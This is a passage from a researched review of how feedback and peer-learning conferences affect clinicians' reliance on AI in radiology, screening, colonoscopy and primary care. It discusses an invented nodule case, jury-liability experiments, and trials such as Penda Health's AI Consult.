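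Researchers have not tested this sequence. The second vote has the same weaknesses as any reading made after a first answer has been recorded, so it is only a rough guide to how much the AI persuades physicians in everyday practice.

### One case from Dr Ellis's report

The first case in Dr Ellis's invented report concerned a 9-millimetre nodule behind the right first rib. The department had found the nodule through its own search of later CT scans, so it could use the case both in the report and at a conference. If a colleague had submitted the case for peer learning, the department would have had to keep it out of Dr Ellis's results.

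Dr Malik, the conference lead, presents the case in September without naming the reader, and thirteen radiologists vote. Dr Osei, who delivers the individual reports, does not help prepare the conference.

| Stage | What the room sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The X-ray and the patient's history | 8 of 13 mark the nodule |
| 2 | The AI output, which contains no mark | 5 of 13 still mark it |
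| 3 | The first read and the final report | The reader marked the nodule, opened the AI output a minute later, and signed a normal report |
| 4 | The CT scan from seven weeks later | The nodule is where the eight had marked it |

Three of the eight colleagues who had marked the nodule dropped the finding after seeing the AI output, as the reader had done. This suggests the problem isn't limited to one person, but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for the share who would mark the nodule unaided runs from 36% to 82%. One of the 13 votes may also have come from Dr Ellis, who knew the case was coming and could not abstain without revealing whose it was.

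The group then discusses why the missing mark was so persuasive. Several people say they took it to mean the software had examined the spot and judged it harmless. Dr Malik points out that the software often doesn't mark nodules that lie behind a rib or the heart. Someone else asks what the reporting system does when the AI finds nothing, and the coordinator explains that it automatically fills in "The lungs are clear." Once the reader had deleted the mention of the nodule, the report looked ready to sign.

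If the first read had also been normal, the conference would have focused on the overlapping shadows of the rib and collarbone. Without a first read, Dr Malik could have said only that some colleagues saw the nodule and then dropped the finding.

The group agrees on separate actions for readers, the workflow and the AI supplier.

From October, all 16 radiologists will hide the AI output and look again before they delete a nodule, as Dr Ellis agreed to do in July. Dr Malik will count the extra CT scans they request over the following three months.

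The manager of the imaging system will remove the automatic sentence by the end of October. Radiologists will then have to enter a finding of clear lungs deliberately.

*AI supplier.* The coordinator sends the supplier the anonymised image and the software version. The supplier replies that the software scored the nodule 11 out of 100, but the hospital displays only marks that score 15 or more. Lowering the threshold to 10 would have revealed 5 of the 14 nodules that the software left unmarked between January and June. It would also have added 540 false marks, or 108 for each additional nodule. The department keeps the threshold at 15 and asks the supplier to replace "No nodule" with "No mark above threshold".

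A British department would also report the case to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the medical-device regulator. The Royal College of Radiologists defines an adverse incident as one that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. A seven-week delay in finding a nodule fits that definition. The department should make the report itself, even if it has already told the supplier.

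### Who may see the records

Radiologists will be reluctant to discuss their errors if a manager can use the discussion against them. The British draft therefore requires a "firewall". Departments may not use REALM records in performance management, complaints or investigations, and the conference lead may not also be the governance lead. An appraisal can include an individual's attendance record but not the content of the cases.

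American rules are similar on this point. Under the ACR's sample policies, the people who decide whether a radiologist may practise at the hospital do not receive peer-learning content. The more advanced version counts participation towards an evaluation of professionalism. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, still requires an evaluation of each physician about every nine months using measures specific to that physician, but these do not have to be peer-review scores.

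Individual reports on AI use are harder to protect in this way. They contain the kind of personal error rate that the British draft keeps out of REALMs and assigns to governance. If a department promises to use these reports only for learning, it should say whether there are exceptions, such as for a reader whose results suggest a danger to patients.

Records that are kept out of a physician's appraisal may not be protected in a lawsuit. The American College of Radiology describes RADPEER reports as privileged and cites a Virginia statute that prohibits their disclosure. A department in another state has to check whether its own law protects such records, and whether that protection covers a peer-learning conference or a report on AI use. Under the draft standards, British departments should decline requests for REALM records from complaint or investigation teams, but a professional standard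 cannot by itself override a court order. The Canadian and Swiss programmes that RSNA describes also need local legal advice, because removing names from a case does not make its records legally confidential.

Haas and colleagues kept no conference records, so they had none to disclose. They describe the lack of records as their study's main limitation, and without records a department cannot check whether anyone carried out the agreed actions. A reasonable compromise is to record attendance, anonymised learning points and agreed actions, but not who said what. The department should assume that a court can still obtain the original report, the images and the software logs, since these existed before the conference.

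### How jurors may view an error made with AI

A study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, gives some idea of how a jury might judge a radiologist who used AI. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage on CT. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In both versions of the case, the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had disagreed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

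This was under-reliance on correct advice, not a shared error. An earlier experiment by Bernstein's group, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors, did include one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the case of a missed brain haemorrhage.

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
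|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the haemorrhage | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the haemorrhage | Nearly 75% |

Participants judged a radiologist who had rejected correct AI advice much more harshly than one who had shared the AI's mistake. If real juries respond the same way, radiologists have a legal reason to agree with the software. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is too high and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. This pressure works against any feedback programme that encourages radiologists to trust their own well-founded judgement.

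The participants judged a short written case, whereas a real jury would hear evidence from both sides. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how each detail affects opinion than of how often a radiologist would lose in court.

Neither experiment tested a case like Dr Ellis's, in which the radiologist first saw the abnormality and then deleted it because the AI had not marked it. The 2026 results favour reading both before and after seeing the AI output, but in that experiment the radiologist reached the same conclusion both times. A correct first read, if stored, could instead count against the radiologist, because a patient's lawyer could use it to prove that the radiologist had seen the nodule. A department should get legal advice on how long to keep first reads, and who may see them, before it starts recording them. Reading twice also takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged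 in an interview with AJMC (2026).

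## Whether feedback changes how clinicians read images

Researchers have studied feedback for longer, and with better measures, among clinicians who read images without AI than among those who read with it. They have mainly studied mammography readers, endoscopists who search live video of the bowel, and pathologists who grade tissue under a microscope.

Studies in these fields measure success in different ways. Some measure whether readers score higher on test cases with known answers, though readers who do may read no better at work. Some measure whether readers agree more with one another, which is an improvement only if they agree on the right answer. Others measure whether readers diagnose patients more accurately. This is the purpose of the feedback, but it is the hardest result to demonstrate because a missed disease can take years to appear.

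### Recalling fewer women without reading better

Screening programmes often give readers feedback on their recall rate, the share of women they call back for further tests. A reader can lower this rate by getting better at telling cancer from normal tissue, or by requiring stronger suspicion before recalling anyone. The second change raises the reader's decision threshold without changing their ability to tell the two apart.

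Suppose a reader interprets 10,000 mammograms, 80 of them from women with cancer. The reader detects 80% of the cancers and correctly clears 94% of the other women. After feedback about a high recall rate, the reader might change in one of two ways.

| | Before feedback | Stricter threshold only | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Specificity | 94% | 97% | 97% |
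| Women recalled | 659 | 354 | 362 |
| Recalled women with cancer | 64 (9.7%) | 56 (15.8%) | 64 (17.7%) |
| Cancers missed | 16 | 24 | 16 |

A standard measure of discrimination is d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), where z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. It assumes that a reader's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for women with and without cancer. Before feedback, d′ is 0.84 + 1.55, or about 2.4. With the stricter threshold, it is 0.52 + 1.88, also about 2.4. It rises only for the reader in the last column, to about 2.7.

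The two outcomes would look much the same on a feedback report. In both, the recall rate falls from 6.6% to about 3.5%, and a larger share of recalled women have cancer. The eight extra missed cancers would appear later as interval cancers. The number of cancers detected falls from 64 to 56, but a drop of that size in a single year could easily be chance.

A programme may reasonably choose a stricter threshold, accepting a few more missed cancers to spare hundreds of women unnecessary tests, but it should not describe the change as more accurate reading.

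### Audits and test sets in mammography

About every three years, auditors visit each group of radiologists that reads mammograms for the Dutch screening programme. They check the group's recall rate, cancer detection rate, and share of recalled women who have cancer against national targets. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) examines these audits for 12 groups, which read 6.8 million mammograms between 2010 and 2019.

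The auditors made 37 recommendations, all about the recall rate. Follow-up figures were available for 24, and in 17 of these the rate changed or stayed stable as the auditors had advised. In 11 of the 17, the group met the target a year later. There was no comparison group without audits. Auditors mostly gave advice to groups with unusual rates, so some of the 17 rates would probably have moved back towards the average anyway.

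One group's results are stronger evidence of an effect. In 2014 it recalled 12.4% of women attending their first screening, and only 4.9% of those recalled had cancer. In early 2015, auditors strongly advised it to recall fewer women. By 2016 its recall rate had fallen to just over 6%, although the median across all groups had risen from 5.5% to 7.0%. A second recommendation to the group in 2018 had no lasting effect.

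In 2014, the group may have had trouble identifying which women to recall, as well as a low threshold for recalling them. Another group recalled only 3.6% of women at their first screening that year, yet found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the first group's 6.1. If the two had differed only in their thresholds, the group that recalled more women should have found more cancers. The difference in detection could still be due to chance, since an average group read only about 6,800 first screenings that year, or to differences in the populations the groups served. But advice to recall fewer women would not by itself show radiologists which women to recall.

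The auditors gave the group with the low recall rate the opposite advice in 2017. Its recall rate rose, and by 2019 it was detecting more cancers, as expected with a lower threshold for recall. The audits lacked complete data on interval cancers, so Geertse and colleagues could not determine whether groups that reduced their recall rates missed more cancers. They suggest adding individual feedback and specific action plans, because the auditors told radiologists what rate to reach but not how to reach it.

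Test sets can give readers feedback without waiting for patients' outcomes. In 2021 the British PERFORMS scheme offered an optional set designed to teach readers which features do not need recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, report that 409 readers took it, and that the 317 who also took the regular rounds before and after had a significantly lower recall rate in the later round. The study had no comparison group that skipped the special set, so easier normal cases in the later round could also explain the drop. The drop is also compatible with a stricter threshold for recall, for the reason shown in the table.

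The area under the curve (AUC) avoids the threshold problem. It is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared 447 readers' AUCs on the PERFORMS test with three years of their screening results. Readers with high sensitivity at work had higher AUCs than those whose sensitivity and specificity were both low, so PERFORMS scores reflect real ability to some extent. But the study compared different readers, so it does not show that a reader whose score rises after feedback will also find more cancers in patients.

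Radiologists' results in a test can differ considerably from their results in practice. The Dutch breast cancer screening programme once set its recall target from a study in which radiologists read a selected set of cases. That study predicted that recalling 2% of women would detect 4.52 cancers per 1,000. In 2011, the programme recalled 2.14% of women and detected 6.3 cancers per 1,000, according to *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*. The study's artificial setting may explain the difference, although the programme had also changed from film to digital mammography.

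### Finding more polyps in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is one of the best settings for feedback on visual diagnosis. Endoscopists look for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, and remove them. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer. Adenomas are common, and pathology usually confirms them within days. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of screened patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with low rates have more patients who later develop bowel cancer.

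Bishay, Causada-Calo and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between endoscopist feedback and improvements in colonoscopy quality indicators*, pooled 12 studies with 33,184 colonoscopies. Feedback was associated with a 21% relative increase in adenoma detection (95% interval 9% to 34%), enough to raise a rate of 25% to about 30%. The increase was 62% for endoscopists with low initial rates, 19% for those in the middle, and a non-significant 6% for those with high rates. Some of this difference may again be due to rates returning towards the average.

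A randomised trial supports a more cautious conclusion. In *Nationally Automated Colonoscopy Performance Feedback Increases Polyp Detection*, Catlow, Sharp and colleagues (2024) randomised 36 English hospital centres with 541 endoscopists. For nine months, endoscopists in 19 centres received a monthly email that compared their polyp counts with a minimum and an aspirational standard, and recommended actions based on how they worked. Endoscopists in the other 17 centres continued with whatever feedback they usually received.

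The main outcome was the number of polyps found per 100 procedures, adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. It was 7% higher with the emails, but this was not statistically significant, as the confidence interval ran from a 1% decrease to a 14% increase. Endoscopists found at least one polyp in a significantly larger share of procedures, a relative increase of 10%. That was a secondary outcome without the same adjustment for patients, so it cannot replace the main result. The pandemic also prevented the researchers from recruiting the 50 centres they had wanted.

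Endoscopists in the comparison group improved almost as much. Their adjusted count rose from about 88 polyps per 100 procedures to 104 in the ninth month, while the count in the feedback group rose from 98 to 115. Without a comparison group, the whole 17% gain in the feedback group would have looked like an effect of the emails. However, the comparison group received some feedback too, and some of its members knew that researchers were watching their results, so the trial may have underestimated what feedback can do for endoscopists who have had none.

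Catlow and colleagues conclude that the gains did not last after the emails stopped, but the evidence for this is weak. In the three months afterwards, the adjusted count was still 9% higher in the feedback group. There were far fewer procedures in that period, and the interval ran from −6% to 23%, so the gain may have either faded or persisted.

The feedback reports encouraged endoscopists to use a drug that relaxes the bowel and to withdraw the instrument slowly enough to inspect the bowel wall. Endoscopists who received feedback gave the drug in 38.9% of procedures, compared with 27.6% in the other group, but they did not spend longer withdrawing the instrument. Prescribing a drug takes little time, whereas a longer inspection is difficult on an overbooked day. The evidence that slower withdrawal improves detection is much stronger than the evidence for the drug.

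Only a third of the endoscopists in the feedback group visited the trial's website, which offered further teaching material. Those who visited it found more polyps than those who did not (118 per 100 procedures compared with 102). This difference does not prove that the website helped, because conscientious endoscopists may be more likely both to visit a website and to search carefully.

Teaching may add to the effect of giving clinicians their performance figures. In *Leadership training to improve adenoma detection rate in screening colonoscopy*, Kaminski, Anderson and colleagues (2016) randomised 40 Polish centres whose leaders had adenoma detection rates of 25% or lower. Half the centres received individual results. In the other half, the leaders also had their technique assessed, took hands-on training and received feedback afterwards. In the second year after the training began, centre-wide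 detection rates had improved by an average of 3.9 percentage points more in the training group. Every centre received some feedback, so the trial measured the benefit of training and not of feedback itself.

*Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection*, a controlled study of endoscopist training, shows why researchers need a comparison group over several years. The study gives these adenoma detection rates for patients who had tested positive for blood in the stool:

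| | Trained endoscopists | Untrained endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| 2015 | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| 2016 | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| 2017 | 68.5% | 62.7% |
| 2018 | 63.3% | 57.1% |

A department that looked only at the trained group would have judged the training a success in 2016 and a failure in 2018, when the group's rate was lower than before training. In both years, the trained endoscopists did better than the untrained ones, whose rate had fallen further.

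### From polyps to cancers

Endoscopists can raise their adenoma detection rate by finding tiny growths that might never have caused harm, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean fewer cancers. *Relative Efficacies of Interventions to Improve the Quality of Screening-Related Colonoscopy* (2024) combined 124 randomised trials of 37 techniques, devices and other measures. Nine raised the adenoma detection rate, but none improved the detection of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. In *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates*, endoscopists who completed a procedure sheet and received feedback found more flat adenomas and more adenomas under 5 millimetres, but no more high-grade ones.

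Evidence from Poland is more encouraging. The Hospitalist's *ADR improvement is possible* describes a study of 294 endoscopists who received annual feedback and 146,860 people they screened between 2004 and 2008. Patients of endoscopists whose adenoma detection rate improved had fewer interval cancers and fewer deaths from bowel cancer. NEJM Clinician's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate* explains that researchers divided endoscopists into five groups by detection rate and defined improvement as moving up a group or staying in the top one. The median follow-up was six years.

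Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that feedback improves diagnosis in a way that matters to patients. But all the endoscopists received feedback, and the study compared those who improved with those who did not, who may have differed in motivation, equipment or training. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the adenoma detection rate is a suitable target for feedback than that feedback caused the improvement.

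### Dutch reports on tumour grading

The best-documented feedback programme in pathology aimed to make grading more consistent for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts. Pathologists grade it from I to III by how abnormal the cells look, and doctors use the grade when deciding on radiotherapy. Dutch laboratories graded so differently that a patient's grade could depend on where her tissue was examined. In March 2018, each laboratory received a report comparing its proportions of the three grades with those of other, anonymous laboratories.

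van Dooijeweert, van Diest and colleagues (2020), in *Grading variation in 2,934 patients with ductal carcinoma in situ*, compared 31 laboratories in the year before the report and the year after. Before it, one laboratory assigned grade II to 9.1% of its cases and another to 83.3%. Afterwards, the range was 10.0% to 62.2%. The range for grade III also narrowed slightly, but the range for grade I widened, from between 0% and 21.1% to between 2.7% and 30.0%.

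The narrower range for grade II is limited evidence because it depends on the two most extreme laboratories. The median laboratory graded 48 cases in the first year and 39 in the second. If 31 laboratories each graded 40 cases in the same way, chance differences among their patients would still produce a range of about 30 percentage points. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues also added up how far each laboratory was from the national proportions for all three grades. The average total fell from 27.2% to 24.1%, but the change in individual laboratories was not statistically significant. The spread between laboratories in high-grade diagnoses, adjusted for tumour size and type of surgery, hardly changed.

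Ten laboratories also received results for their individual pathologists. Their average deviation fell from 24.0% to 17.1%, while that of the others fell from 28.8% to 27.5%. This agrees with the Cochrane finding that individual feedback works better than team feedback, but these ten laboratories had chosen to identify their pathologists and may have been keener to improve. The differences in how many laboratories moved closer to the national figures were not significant either.

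Even a large drop in variation would not have shown that the grades were more accurate, because the reports used the national average as the target and no one established the correct grade of each case. Pathologists also used different grading systems, so a laboratory could differ from the average because it followed the recommended system more closely than its peers. Pathologists would probably have to agree on one system before feedback could make their grading consistent.

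### Whether conferences reduce errors

Studies of peer learning mostly measure participation or opinion, as the emergency radiology survey did. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that attendance rises if radiologists can review the cases online whenever they like, but higher attendance does not show that they later misread fewer images.

*Imaging intensive care patients* found that imaging-related errors became significantly less frequent at one hospital after its radiologists and intensive care doctors began meeting to discuss patients' scans. Because the treating doctors took part, radiologists could learn clinical details that they might not have known when reading the scan. A radiologists' conference about old, anonymised cases would not offer the same benefit. The count also included only errors that staff identified, so it could have fallen because staff were looking less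 thoroughly.

Evidence from Leeds in England is less favourable. Five years of discrepancy meetings there produced a list of recurring errors, which the organisers used to plan teaching (*Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?*). Recurrence does not prove that the meetings failed, because the same types of error could have become rarer. To find out, the department would have needed to count errors per 1,000 reports, using the same method each year.

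Meetings can change habits that colleagues can check. *A Review on the Quality of Colonoscopy Reporting* describes a 1991 study in which monthly quality meetings reduced the share of deficient endoscopy reports from 91.6% to 33%. An endoscopist who learns that a report must include an item can add it the next day. Learning to notice a faint nodule is much harder, and the radiologist usually gets no immediate sign of success.

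### What carries over to AI-assisted reading

The biggest difference between colonoscopy and breast screening is the number of useful cases. At the average rate in the English trial, an endoscopist who performs 150 colonoscopies a year finds polyps in more than 60 of them. In breast screening, *Look how far we have come* puts the rate at about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women in high-income countries and warns that ordinary audits may need several years to judge a reader. At the lower rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 40 cancers. If the AI missed one in five, only eight cases a year would show whether the radiologist catches cancers that the AI misses. Even a real improvement from catching four of the eight to catching six could not be distinguished from chance.

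Radiologists also learn patient outcomes too late. An endoscopist can remember last week's examination when the pathology result arrives, but a radiologist who learns of an interval cancer eight months later will probably not remember the mammogram or what the AI output suggested. A record of the first read preserves the radiologist's decision, but it cannot provide the prompt feedback that makes practice instructive.

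Endoscopists also have a simple goal in colonoscopy, because finding more adenomas is usually better. Readers can't improve simply by accepting AI advice more or less often, and the distinction between threshold and discrimination applies here too. Suppose that after feedback a reader's relative self-reliance rises from 65% to 85%, while relative AI reliance falls from 75% to 55%. The two still add up to 140%, so the reader has become harder to persuade but is about as good as before at telling right advice from wrong.

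Test sets with planted errors can include frequent errors and give immediate answers, the conditions that make colonoscopy suitable for feedback. They are probably the best way to practise weighing AI advice, but the mammography evidence is a reason not to treat a better test score as proof of better care.

Departments can also give feedback on actions that occur often and leave a record, such as entering a first read before opening the AI output, or hiding the output before deleting a finding. The colonoscopy trial suggests that clinicians will adopt quick actions more readily than slow ones. It also shows the risk of choosing an action because it is easy to count, since the endoscopists gave the drug more often but the benefit to their patients remained uncertain.

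## Whether feedback changes how clinicians weigh AI advice

Only one experiment appears to have given radiologists figures on their own use of AI and then measured how they read scans with it. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to look for clinically significant prostate cancer, the kind that doctors would usually treat, on MRI scans. Biopsy or surgery had established the correct answer for every scan.

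In the first round, each radiologist read 75 scans. For each one, they recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis with an outline around any suspected tumour, and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was a research model that the team had trained on 1,211 other cases.

At least 30 days later, the radiologists logged in again and saw a page of their own results. It listed how often they had disagreed with the AI, how many diagnoses they had changed after seeing its output, and how many of those changes were right or wrong. It also gave the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of the radiologist alone, the radiologist with AI, and the AI alone. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures correctly before they could continue. They then read 100 scans, 50 of them repeated from the first round. This time the AI output was on the screen from the start, and they did not record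 a first read without it.

### Results on the repeated scans

On the 50 repeated scans, the radiologists' accuracy with AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, a difference of four correct readings out of 400 (eight radiologists each read 50 scans). The AI alone was right on 70.0% of the scans. The radiologists found two more cancers in the second round and raised six more false alarms. None of the changes was statistically significant, but each accuracy figure has a margin of error of almost five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

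Comparing all the scans would give a more favourable result. The radiologists' accuracy with AI was 66.2% on the 75 scans in the first round and 69.6% on the 100 in the second. However, the AI's own accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.0% even though the model was unchanged, so the second set was probably easier. The radiologists were 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the AI before the feedback and 6.4 points less accurate after it.

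The published counts can also be used to work out how often the radiologists ended up agreeing with wrong output. The figures below combine all eight.

| Final reading | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed a cancer and the radiologist did too | 16 of 32 (50%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| AI raised a false alarm and the radiologist agreed | 104 of 152 (68%) | 114 of 160 (71%) |
| AI was right and the radiologist disagreed | 83 of 416 (20%) | 112 of 608 (18%) |

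After the feedback, the radiologists agreed slightly more often with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is consistent with a small general shift towards the AI and no improvement in telling good advice from bad. The differences are small enough that a change in the scans could explain them, since only half of the second-round scans had appeared in the first round.

In the second round, the radiologists corrected 47% of the cancers the AI had missed and 29% of its false alarms. Chen and colleagues write that the radiologists were better at catching false alarms, but this is true only of the counts, which were 46 false alarms and 15 misses. The AI had raised five times as many false alarms as it had missed cancers. A department choosing cases for feedback should compare the percentage of each type of mistake that was corrected, because counts mostly reflect which mistake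 the software makes more often.

### Where the errors came from

In the first round, 120 final readings agreed with a wrong AI output. In 112 of them, the radiologist had made the same error before seeing the output. In the other eight, the radiologist switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, and no radiologist did this more than twice. Even if the feedback had prevented every such switch, accuracy would have risen only from 66.2% to 67.5%.

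Under-reliance was a much larger problem. In 80 readings, the radiologist kept a wrong first diagnosis even though the AI's was right. Relative AI reliance was 29 out of 109 (27%), while relative self-reliance was 64 out of 72 (89%). The two add up to about 115%, so the radiologists had some ability to tell when the AI was right, but they seldom acted on its advice.

If the radiologists had accepted every output in that round, they would have corrected 83 errors and introduced 64 new ones. Their accuracy would have risen to the AI's 69.3%, but they would have shared all 184 of the AI's errors, up from 120. A department that judged feedback only by overall accuracy could therefore count an increase in shared errors as a success.

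The feedback page was poorly suited to the problem these radiologists had. It counted the diagnoses they had changed, but not the correct advice they had rejected. They had to infer those rejections from the accuracy figures, in which the AI scored higher than seven of the eight radiologists had alone and tied with the eighth. The page contained only totals, so the radiologists could not see which scans they had misread or what kind of finding had misled them. It also left out colleagues' results and recommended actions, both of which were associated with larger effects in at least some of the feedback trials outside AI. A programme with these features might work better, but this experiment did not test one.

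Changes in opposite directions may also cancel out in the average. One radiologist's final diagnosis differed from the AI's on 2 of 75 scans in the first round. In the second round, this radiologist disagreed with the AI on 11 of 100 scans and was right on 3 of those 11. Another radiologist disagreed on a third of the scans in the first round and a fifth in the second. Both moved towards the middle of the group, but unusual rates tend to do that even without feedback, so this is weak evidence that the radiologists were responding to the feedback.

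In surveys after each round, the radiologists' average rating for trust in the AI fell from 3 out of 5 to 2.5, and their rating for its accuracy from 2.4 to 2.1. Yet they had seen figures showing that the AI did at least as well as they did, and in the second round they agreed with it slightly more often. Perhaps they judged it by mistakes they could see for themselves. They complained, for example, about its performance in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. A department that surveyed only trust would have misjudged how their reliance on the AI had changed.

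### What the experiment leaves open

No group read the second set of scans without feedback. The radiologists also began receiving feedback when they stopped making a first read, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. If seeing the AI output first lowered accuracy by three percentage points and the feedback raised it by two, accuracy would fall by one point, as observed, even though the feedback had helped. It is equally possible that the feedback lowered accuracy and the new order raised it. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to keep the order of display the same and give feedback to only some of the readers.

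The radiologists also had little over-reliance to correct. They switched to a wrong answer in only eight of 600 readings, so even a perfect remedy would have been hard to detect. The second round had no first read, so nobody can tell how many of the 131 agreements with wrong output were switches. The experiment therefore does not settle whether feedback makes radiologists less likely to accept wrong output. At most, it suggests that a single page of totals is unlikely to change overall accuracy much.

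Combining several readers' opinions had a larger apparent effect than the feedback. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final diagnoses on the repeated scans, accuracy in the first round was 72.0%, compared with 65.7% for the average individual. No department could have eight radiologists read every scan, but the time radiologists spend on individual feedback could instead go to other uses, such as a second reading of difficult cases.

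### Peer comparison at Penda Health

The largest change in how clinicians respond to AI occurred in primary care, where the AI commented on written notes rather than images. Penda Health is a network of clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's entries during a visit. A green signal means no concern, a yellow signal offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red signal opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it. Because the software responds to what the clinician has already written, the clinician usually commits to a decision before seeing the AI's advice.

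Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics. Penda had randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to see the warnings. For the other half, the software ran without displaying anything, so the researchers could count the warnings these clinicians would have received.

In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings (the AI group) left a red warning unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who did not see them. Penda then began sending each clinician in the AI group their personal "left in red" rate and their decile among their peers. Many were surprised by how they compared. Respected colleagues at each clinic offered weekly coaching, and managers praised clinicians who used the tool well. The AI group's rate fell to about 20%, while the other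 group's stayed at about 40%.

The format resembles that of a programme a radiology department might run. Clinicians treated real patients, received their individual figures alongside those of their peers, and discussed the figures with a colleague. But Penda randomised access to the AI, and everyone in the AI group received the feedback, coaching and praise together. Engineers also made the software faster during the first month because its responses often arrived too late to be useful. The study therefore cannot show how much the peer comparison contributed.

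The feedback also did not affect everyone. Among the clinicians who resolved the most warnings, the rate of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. Those who resolved the fewest improved at first but slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that this group may have been generally disengaged, in which case feedback figures would probably have done little for them.

### Learning from the AI and learning to resist it

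Penda's clinicians also began to trigger fewer warnings. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the software's first response on any part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Since Penda had assigned the groups at random, this is fairly good evidence that the clinicians changed their habits in response to the software. For example, clinicians who had repeatedly been warned to record a patient's vital signs could start recording them before the warning appeared.

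This kind of learning is useful when the AI's criticism is correct. To resist wrong advice, a clinician must instead recognise that a warning is mistaken and keep a sound decision. The number of warnings cannot measure that skill, because clinicians would also receive fewer warnings if they adopted bad advice that the software regularly gave.

The peer comparison rewarded clinicians for resolving warnings, whether or not the warnings were right. Penda had reviewed some of the red warnings and judged them generally of high quality, so this was a reasonable way to get clinicians to pay attention to them. But independent physicians who rated a sample of visits found a diagnostic error in only 46% of those that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis. In some of the others, the clinician may have been right to overrule the software, which a clinician with a rate of zero would never have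 done.

The physicians also found a diagnostic error in about 21% of visits where the software's last response on the diagnosis was green. In these visits the clinician had probably made an error that the software did not flag, so the left-in-red rate counted the visits as successes. The percentages are uncertain, because physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Still, they illustrate why a department that wants to reduce shared errors cannot use Penda's measure. In radiology, a similar measure would reward readers for accepting the software's marks, including false alarms, and would omit nodules that the software left unmarked.

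Patients probably benefited on balance. From March, when the active programme began, physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group than in the other group. Fewer patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better eight days later (3.8% compared with 4.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda's safety reports included no cases of harm caused by the AI's advice, although incident reports can miss them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and its staff and Penda's wrote most of the paper.

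### Training people on the AI's mistakes

Telling people how the AI fails seems a more direct way to reduce over-reliance. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 members of the public. They judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They answered once on their own, then again after seeing the AI's answer with the words that influenced it highlighted.

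Some participants also worked through eight training examples, which the researchers hoped would teach them when to trust the AI. In each example, participants looked for faults in the AI's answer and corrected its highlights, then learned whether the AI had been right and which corrections they had missed. The researchers varied the order of the examples because they expected an early mistake by the AI to leave a worse impression than a late one.

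The training made participants rely on the AI less, but not more appropriately. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. The AI was wrong in half of the examples, which may have contributed. Participants had no figure for the AI's true accuracy against which to check their impression.

The participants were not clinicians, and the task involved hotel reviews rather than medical images, so the experiment is weak evidence about how radiologists would respond to a conference on AI errors. But it suggests that a radiologist who has just seen four cases in which the software missed a cancer could leave overestimating how often this happens. Giving the software's actual error rate along with the cases might help.

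Past performance can also appear beside each decision. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of additional help. One group of 18 saw a chart comparing their own performance with the AI's over time. The chart had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.092), although the paper's abstract lists it among the aids that significantly improved it. Showing how confident the AI was in each answer had a clearer effect (p = 0.004). Both results are uncertain because the groups were small and no group answered a third time without additional help. A signal about the present case could plausibly help more than a record of past ones, however, because knowing that the AI is usually right doesn't tell a person whether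 it is right this time.

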